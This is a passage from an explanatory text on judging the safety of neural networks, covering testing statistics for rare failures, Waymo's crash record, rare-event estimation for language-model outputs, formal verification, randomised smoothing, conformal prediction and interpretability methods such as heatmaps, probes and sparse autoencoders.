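These totals apply only if the engineers don't change the network after a failure. If they retrain it to fix the fault, they have a different network and must restart the count from zero.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use. A car's camera takes 108,000 pictures an hour, but they are not independent trials, because a network that misses a cyclist in one picture will probably miss the same cyclist in the next. The number of separate encounters with cyclists is a better count. The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the checkers miss half of them, n trials with no recorded failures only show that the failure rate is below about 6/n.

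### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Engineers knew about this problem long before deep learning. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. One such computer would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 computers running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

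Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined two possible ways around the problem. One was to track how a program's failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs, and extend the trend. In one experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over five rounds of repair. If the trend continued, the program would reach the flight computer's standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For five other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

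The other was to run the tests faster than real time. This can work for a system that receives few inputs. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. A flight computer handles ten inputs a second, so its tests would run no faster than real time. A network that reads X-rays is closer to the slow program, since a computer can run it on a million stored images in a short time. But somebody has to collect those images and establish the right answer for each.

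Backup systems don't avoid the problem either. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli found no way to justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, because checking it would take as much testing as checking the whole system. The assumption is especially doubtful for two neural networks trained on the same data, because both may have learned the same shortcut.

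Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the unknown failure rate. If every failure rate is considered equally likely before testing, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of running another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. For the chance of failure in the next ten hours to be one in a billion, t must be about 10 billion hours, the same figure as for the flight computer.

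### How many miles must a car drive?

Cars are easier to test than flight computers because human drivers set a lower standard. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to test whether they are as safe as human drivers. The column headings give human drivers' rates per 100 million miles.

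| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it is similar to the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

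The 275 million miles follow from the rule of three. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. The last row allows a 20% chance that the test misses the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

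Larger improvements are much easier to detect. If self-driving cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have about an 87% chance of driving 580 million miles with no more than two deaths, which would be enough to show that their death rate was lower.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, nearly as far as the shortest distance the table gives for deaths. It compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

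| Crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any airbag deployed | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals come from applying a standard formula for rare events to those counts, with the human figures taken as exact. They therefore cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not errors in the comparison.

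The human figures come from police reports and mileage records for the counties where Waymo operates. They exclude motorways, and Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The company also raises the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, but it doesn't adjust the figure for serious injuries. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, the human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, and none of the cities gets much snow.

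These choices are unlikely to explain the whole difference. If careful, sober drivers had only half as many serious crashes, the expected number would be 29, and Waymo's 3 would still be about 90% lower. Waymo's crash reports and mileage are public, so outsiders can check the calculation. The company used the same general approach in a 2025 journal study covering 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Other companies are harder to assess. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

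The record is too short to judge deaths separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would not quite show, with 95% confidence, that Waymo was no worse than average. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare deaths meaningfully, and it counts them together with serious injuries. A system that causes fewer serious injuries probably also causes fewer deaths, but it could in principle prevent many moderate crashes and still cause a few very severe ones.

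In simulation, Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but replaying human crashes can't reveal a crash that only a computer would cause.

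### What an update does to the evidence

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many versions of its software, but the rule of three assumes a single unchanged system. Retraining can introduce new errors even when average accuracy improves.

Suppose a new version has driven 20 million miles without a serious crash. By the rule of three, its serious-crash rate is below 0.15 per million miles. The human rate in Waymo's comparison is 0.21, so the new version's own record shows only that its rate is at least 29% lower than that of human drivers. The combined record shows a reduction of at least 85%, but applying that figure to the new version assumes that the update did not make it much less safe.

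Waymo combines the versions because splitting the miles would leave too few for each, and notes that researchers do the same when they study automatic braking systems from several manufacturers. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring how much good the service has done, but engineers need other evidence, such as tests of what the update changed, to decide whether the next version is safe to release.

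### Using what engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the test results, although engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious way to use that knowledge. Engineers state only what they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions for the rest.

For example, a team wants to show that a network fails less than once in a million trials. From its design and the record of an earlier version, the team is 90% confident that the rate is at most one in 10 million. The least favourable case is that a good network fails exactly once in 10 million trials and a bad one fails only slightly more than once in a million, because a clean test then does least to tell them apart. If θ is the team's starting confidence, its confidence after n clean trials is

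θe^(−n/10,000,000) / [θe^(−n/10,000,000) + (1 − θ)e^(−n/1,000,000)].

| Starting confidence θ | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 0.83 million |
| 95% | none |

Strong prior evidence reduces the testing by almost three quarters, but weak evidence requires more testing than the rule of three. The last row shows the danger of the method. A team that starts out 95% confident needs no test at all, so its conclusion depends entirely on whether that confidence was justified. Prior knowledge also can't make the most extreme targets practical to test. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, a team that was already 90% confident of a rate ten times lower would still need 830 million hours without a failure, or about 95,000 years.

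### Making rare failures easier to measure

Testers can reduce the number of trials by concentrating on situations where failures are likely. Suppose a car's network fails on 1% of trips in thick fog at night, that such trips make up one in 10,000, and that it never fails on other trips. Random testing would find about one failure per million trips. If the testers simulate 10,000 foggy night trips instead, they will see about 100 failures. They can then multiply the 1% failure rate by the share of trips that are in such fog, one in 10,000, to get the overall rate of one in a million.

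In this method, called importance sampling, testers multiply each failure by the frequency of its situation in real use divided by its frequency in the test. They must know how often fog occurs and have chosen the right situations. If the network also fails in low sun and the test includes few such cases, the estimate will probably be too low.

Importance sampling also works for language models, where the rare event may be a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method is less dependable for rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, reports that importance sampling over a model's inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest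 outputs. The resulting estimate is zero, the same as for a safe model.

The same paper splits a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If one in ten samples reaches a first level of danger, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on for nine levels, the final probability is one in a billion. Measuring this takes 9,000 samples, 1,000 for each step, instead of billions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts similar methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry.

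In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tried a related method on a small model that writes children's stories. The model writes many stories at once, and a program pauses it at intervals to group the unfinished ones. The program copies stories from rare groups and discards some from common ones, then adjusts their weights so that the total probability stays the same. The estimate is therefore correct on average, however the program groups the stories.

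After one story opening, the model wrote something toxic about 12 times in a million. Grouping the stories first by the model's internal activations and later by the toxicity of the text halved the number of samples needed. Grouping them by toxicity throughout took about 2.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling, probably because the first few words give little sign of what will follow. Testers therefore can't always tell in advance whether a more sophisticated method will do better than a simple one.

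### Extrapolating from the worst cases

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates risks that are too rare to appear in a test. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time in a small test and still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering it. The researchers measured this probability for each request, then extended the trend in the ten highest probabilities to the larger number of requests the model would receive in use.

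They found that −ln p tends to fall as a power of n, where p is the highest probability of a harmful answer among n requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 0.03% chance of getting a harmful answer, so that −ln p is 8, and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.25% chance, so that −ln p is 6. Each tenfold increase in requests then multiplies −ln p by 0.75. For 10,000 requests it would be 4.5, a chance of 1.1%, and for 100,000 it would be about 3.4, a chance of 3.4%.

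Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Forecasts this imprecise can't support a final safety claim, but they could give a developer reason to delay a release. They covered at most about a thousand times as many requests as the test, and they depended on users continuing to make the same kinds of request.

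### Sampling and searching

Engineers can search directly for failures instead of sampling. In a driving simulator, a program can vary a pedestrian's speed, the position of the sun and the timing of a passing lorry, keep whichever changes bring the car closest to a collision, and repeat. This may find a crash in an hour that random testing would miss for years. But it doesn't measure how often the crash would happen, and a flaw in the simulator may have caused it. Jones and colleagues note that searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss real ones by testing the wrong conditions.

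Sampling can also miss failures that a search finds easily. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved this for random changes to an image. The effects of these changes mostly cancel out, as in the earlier example with 10,000 pixels. If the nearest boundary between two answers is flat, the chance that a random change crosses it shrinks exponentially as the number of pixel values grows.

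A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a random change five times as long as the smallest successful attack typically moves the image only about 9% (5/√3,072) of the way to the boundary.

To test this, Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 categories apart and found small changes that fooled them on about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. When the random changes were up to five times as large as the successful attack, they altered the network's answer on only 2.6% of the images, so random testing at that size would have missed the vulnerability in the other 97%. At up to ten times the size, they altered the answer on 41%. The calculation for a flat boundary predicts almost none in either case, so the real boundaries must curve, or lie closer to the images than the attack revealed.

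If 2,000 random changes of a given size to an image all leave the network's answer the same, the rule of three implies that fewer than 0.15% of such changes alter it. That may be all an engineer needs to know about a grainy camera. But it doesn't rule out a much smaller change that always alters the answer, which matters if someone might tamper with the picture or if a camera fault adds the same pattern to every image. Finding such a change requires a search, and if one search finds nothing, a better one might still succeed.

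## What can be proved about a network?

Sampling and searching both try inputs one at a time, so they can always miss a failure on an untested input. Formal verification covers a whole region of inputs at once. Engineers choose the region and a property that the output must have, and a program tries to prove that every input in the region gives an output with that property. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish verification from testing by this provable guarantee. If the property does not hold, the program can return a counterexample, an input in the region whose output lacks the property. The program may also run out of time before it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

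### A proof by cases

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.6)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1

Suppose y is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, so the network is right whenever y is above zero. The task is to prove that y is above zero for every x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and every x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.

The quickest method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest values that each unit can take. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and so does h₁. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.6 lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3. The lowest y would then be 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.1, and the highest 0.5 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. This range includes zero, so it doesn't settle the sign of y. The lower bound is too low because it combines h₁ = 0.1, which requires x₁ to be 0.4, with h₂ = 0.3, which requires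 x₁ to be 0.6.

Splitting the region according to whether h₂ is active removes the problem. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.6, h₂ is zero and y = x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ + x₂ is more than 0.6, h₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 0.6. Then x₁ cancels out and y = 0.7 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. These cases cover every input, so y is at least 0.1 and the network is correct throughout the region.

Branch and bound is the general form of this method. The program computes bounds for the whole region, and if they are too loose to prove the property, it picks a unit that could be either active or inactive and treats the two cases separately. It drops a case as soon as the bounds prove the property there, and splits the remaining cases again. Each uncertain unit can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. A unit such as h₁, which is active everywhere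 in the region, needs no split.

Tighter bounds also reduce the number of splits needed. A ReLU's output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of its input range. For h₂ this gives h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ + x₂ − 0.6) + 0.075, and therefore y ≥ 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ + 0.475. The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.05, at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3. This proves without any split that y is positive, because the line bounds h₂ in terms of the same inputs that determine h₁. The engineers would need a split only to prove a stronger result, such as y ≥ 0.08.

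### Networks that steer aircraft

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and 45 small networks totalling under 3 megabytes could replace it. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, even no failures in those runs would show only that the system fails in fewer than about two in a million such encounters.

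The Reluplex program treats the network as a set of linear equations and lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it looks for a counterexample. It then repairs those units one by one, and splits on a unit only after several repairs have failed. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, the program did not split on most of the 300 units.

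The program proved that all 42 networks tested never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Another property, about distant and slower aircraft, took about 110 hours of computing. The program proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the lookup table's. The researchers had already seen signs of this fault in simulations and planned to correct it by retraining.

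### What verifiers can handle now

The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which 13 programs competed in July 2026. Three programs settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property within the limit of 116 seconds per combination. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on five sets of problems.

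| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about turning advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Filters for sentences put to chatbots | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its category | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values do not alter the answer | 18 | 0 | 0 |
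| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to all pixels do not alter the answer | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 per pixel do not alter the answer | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Other problems involved the stability of a drone's controller, the limits of a power grid and the remaining life of aircraft parts. VGGNet16, the largest network in the contest, is far smaller than a leading language model. A separate language model turns each sentence into a vector before the sentence filters process it, and the proof covers only a box of these vectors.

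The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Transformers use operations other than weighted sums and ReLUs, and bounds on those operations tend to be looser. The organisers of the transformer problems had also removed the images that were easy to verify, so the 123 proofs out of 200 understate how often verification succeeds on such networks.

A verifier is itself a program and can have bugs. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The contest accepts a reported proof unless another program finds a valid counterexample, and the organisers had removed the images for which a search could find one. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported results on other problems, so its 77 extra proofs need independent confirmation. Even α,β-CROWN made one error, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck,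 which came second, made none, although its developers wrote it in two months, mostly with the language model Claude Opus 4.8.

Rounding is a further source of error, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer running it rounds at every step. If an output is very close to the limit, the network can therefore violate a property that the verifier proved. In the long run, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

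### The price of a provable classifier

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within the limit alters the answer. The competition report gives this figure for networks whose training made them easier to verify. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image.

| Test set | Limit per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
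|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier had an ordinary accuracy of 87.8% and a robust accuracy of 61.6% at 8/255, but a better attack might lower the robust accuracy. No attack within the limit can lower the certified accuracy of 35.5% in the table, but the network that achieves it misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered images. The wide network is more accurate than the standard one at 2/255 but has a lower certified accuracy, at least partly because the verifier ran out of time more often. The wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 60.3% and 74.6%.

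### Proof by adding noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the cost of analysing every unit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from an existing one by adding random noise to the input many times and returning the most frequent answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each pixel value. If the most frequent answer has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, no change to the input shorter than

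R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the new classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof is based on the original classifier that would be easiest to fool, given these probabilities. With two possible answers, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of length 0.5 moves the cloud of noisy inputs one standard deviation towards the boundary, and the probability of the original answer falls from 90% to 61%. At a length of 0.64 the probability reaches 50%, and the answer can flip. For any other classifier with the same starting probabilities, a change of the same length lowers the probability no further. The proof doesn't depend on the network's design,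 so the method works for networks of any size. In 2019 it was the only method that could certify classifiers on full-sized ImageNet photographs.

The length of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.64 could alter a single value by 64% of its range. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, it would alter each by less than half a brightness step.

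| Certified radius | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and the smoothed classifier is slower because it runs the network many times for each answer. Nobody can compute pA exactly, so engineers estimate a lower limit from samples, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, pA is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.37. If 10,000 copies all agreed, the radius would rise only to 1.72. Later work extended smoothing to regions of other shapes and proved limits on what it can achieve, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

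### Answer sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method needs a calibration set, which is a collection of labelled examples not used in training.

Suppose the calibration set has 99 examples. For each one, engineers compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the right answer, so a high score means the network did badly. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, say 0.85. For a new input, the system returns every answer with a score of at most 0.85, which means every answer with a probability of at least 15%. The four-pixel image from the start, with 66% for "1", 24% for "4" and 10% for "7", would get the set {1, 4}.

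If the new example is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds even if the network is badly calibrated or often wrong. But a poor network returns larger sets, and a set that contains every possible answer doesn't help a doctor.

The new example is "like the others" if all 100 are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 99 old examples and the new one is equally probable. Independent examples from one unchanging source meet this condition. It fails when the hospital buys a new scanner after collecting the old examples, or when the new patient comes from a clinic where the disease is rarer. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, the coverage from a particular set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

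Average coverage can hide poor coverage of one group. Among 1,000 patients, 900 might be adults and 100 children. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 846 of the adults (94%) but only 54 of the children (54%), they still cover 900 patients, which is the promised 90%. Engineers can calibrate separately for children, but they must first identify the group and collect enough examples of it. With fewer than nine examples, only a set containing every possible answer guarantees 90% coverage.

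Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that two models can match exactly in accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage and still behave differently later. They add an input that is always zero in the certification data, such as a reading from a sensor that responds only under stress. One model ignores this input and the other gives it a large weight. The models give identical answers until the input changes, and then the second one starts to fail. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certification must also examine how a model reaches its answers. Their example supports a weaker conclusion, because testing or formal verification would also expose the fault if someone thought to include nonzero readings from the sensor.

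### The right property and the right region

A verifier can only check the property that engineers write down, and that property may be wrong. One of the ten ACAS Xu rules required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. The researchers decided that the networks were behaving acceptably, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice and may reasonably advise continuing a turn. A pedestrian detector has no full specification, so engineers prove that small changes to a picture don't alter the answer. A network can pass that check and still consistently mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post.

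A network may satisfy every property proved about it and still be unsafe. The ACAS Xu proofs concern single pieces of advice, but a collision depends on a series of them and on how the aircraft moves in between. Bak and Tran (2022) included this motion in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They started from every state in which two aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, then worked backwards one second at a time to check whether the system could reach any of these states from a safe distance. To keep the number of states finite, they rounded positions, speeds and angles, and used finer rounding whenever the proof failed. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, that the aircraft follows the advice instantly and that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. Even under these assumptions, they found cases in which the original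 networks, without rounding, led to collisions.

Real inputs may also fall outside the region that the proof covers. One set of contest problems covers robot camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre, but a real robot moves much further than that between two pictures. A robustness proof for a photograph covers only that photograph and its near copies. The certified accuracies above are therefore averages over test images, and they can fall under distribution shift like any other test score.

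The region that a proof covers is easier to monitor when a network has few inputs. A simple program can check that the five numbers entering an ACAS Xu network are within that region. But if a faulty sensor reports the other aircraft in the wrong place, the numbers may still pass the check, and the network's advice will be based on the reported position instead of the real one.

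## What can be learned by looking inside a network?

Tests and proofs establish what a network does on certain inputs, but not why. Researchers in interpretability look for the cause by studying what the network's internal numbers represent and how they produce its output. Knowing the cause can help people predict failures that no test has produced yet. Once Pomerleau knew that his steering network followed the grass at the roadside, he could expect trouble on any road without grass. It is hard to show that a proposed cause is the real one, because a wrong explanation can look just as convincing.

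### Heatmaps

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours each pixel of an image by its influence on the answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the answer's logit changes as the pixel gets brighter. In the four-pixel network from the start, the gradient of the logit for "1" is 1.5 for the two left pixels and −1.5 for the two right ones. Another kind multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness, which gives 1.35 and 1.05 for the left pixels and −0.45 for each right pixel. These four values add up to 1.5, and adding the bias of 0.5 gives the full logit of 2.0.

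Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that whether a heatmap highlights something sensible is a poor test of it, although people tend to judge heatmaps this way. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the heatmaps. Randomising the weights destroys everything the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains the network should change completely.

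Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer, changed when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the ReLUs, produced almost the same heatmap however many layers were random. Its heatmaps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a network.

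Some methods gave mixed results. When the heatmap multiplied gradients by brightness, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised many layers. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, no longer matched those in the original heatmap. The outline came from the photograph, because bright shapes stand out whatever the gradients are.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's shape no longer had anything to do with its label.

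A method that fails these checks can still be useful for some tasks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its heatmaps for trained and random networks looked different. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, a heatmap has little else to highlight, so the result of the original check depends partly on the pictures used. Such disagreements are hard to settle because nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary photograph.

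Even a correct heatmap shows only where the influential pixels are. That was enough to expose the side markers on the pneumonia X-rays, but a difference in sharpness or contrast affects the whole image, so a heatmap has no specific location to highlight.

### Correcting the explanation without correcting the network

If a heatmap reveals a shortcut, engineers can try to train the network until the heatmap looks right. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel tested whether this changes what the network relies on in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the type of garment, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut indicated the right answer in up to 95% of the training images but was random in the final test.

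Some of the training methods penalised heatmaps that highlighted anything outside the garment. These methods increased the share of the heatmap's weight on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, so the network had mostly learned to produce better-looking heatmaps.

Adding training images that showed only the garment worked better, raising average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This removed the evidence for the shortcut instead of penalising its appearance in the heatmap. The added images helped most with the square and with strongly matched backgrounds, and less with the tint, which also coloured the garment.

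A heatmap that highlights the coloured square may look wrong but be accurate, because the network does use the square. Dembinsky and colleagues checked this accuracy by altering the pixels that each heatmap ranked as important and measuring the effect on the answer. In one case with strongly matched backgrounds, training on garments alone made the network more accurate and less dependent on the background, yet heatmaps from all six methods became worse guides to which pixels mattered. Heatmaps alone therefore can't show whether a repair has worked. Testing the network with the shortcut removed is more reliable.

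### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on labelled examples of a layer's activations, whereas heatmaps concern the input. It is usually just a weighted sum of those activations. To find out whether a chatbot represents a request as harmful, engineers collect its activations for harmful and harmless requests and train the probe to tell the two sets apart.

A probe can mislead by picking up a shortcut of its own or by finding information that the network does not use. For example, a probe may be able to predict a patient's age from the activations of an X-ray network even if age doesn't affect the network's diagnosis.

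In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion weights. The harmful and harmless examples came from different collections, and at first a probe could partly separate them by formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. After the team evened out the formatting, the probes were nearly perfect, even on other collections and on requests disguised in new ways. They also take little enough computation to run on every request. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so somebody has to know what to look for.

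### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. Because of superposition, a single activation may respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder tries to separate them by rebuilding the layer's activations x from a long list of directions d₁, d₂, and so on, with only a few in use at once:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and each z is the strength of one feature, which is zero or positive. Training minimises the average of

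|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. The constant λ sets the balance.

Suppose a layer has two activations, with values 3 and 4, and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first two directions at strengths 3 and 4, or the third alone at strength 5. Both options rebuild the activations exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. Researchers then name the feature by looking at the texts or images that activate it most. OpenAI found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o this way.

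The shortest description of a network's activations need not be the one the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real networks. Four leading autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance (0% is no better than always guessing the average, and 100% is perfect). Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. They found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, which may matter most in a search for rare failures.

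Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones. In one partly random version, each direction had to stay close to its random starting point throughout training. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on how easily their features could be interpreted, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. On whether changing a feature had the intended effect on the model, the partly random ones scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

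The comparison shows that high scores on the usual measures are weak evidence that trained features are real. It does not show that the features are meaningless, because the partly random versions could still learn something. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which left room for a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful one.

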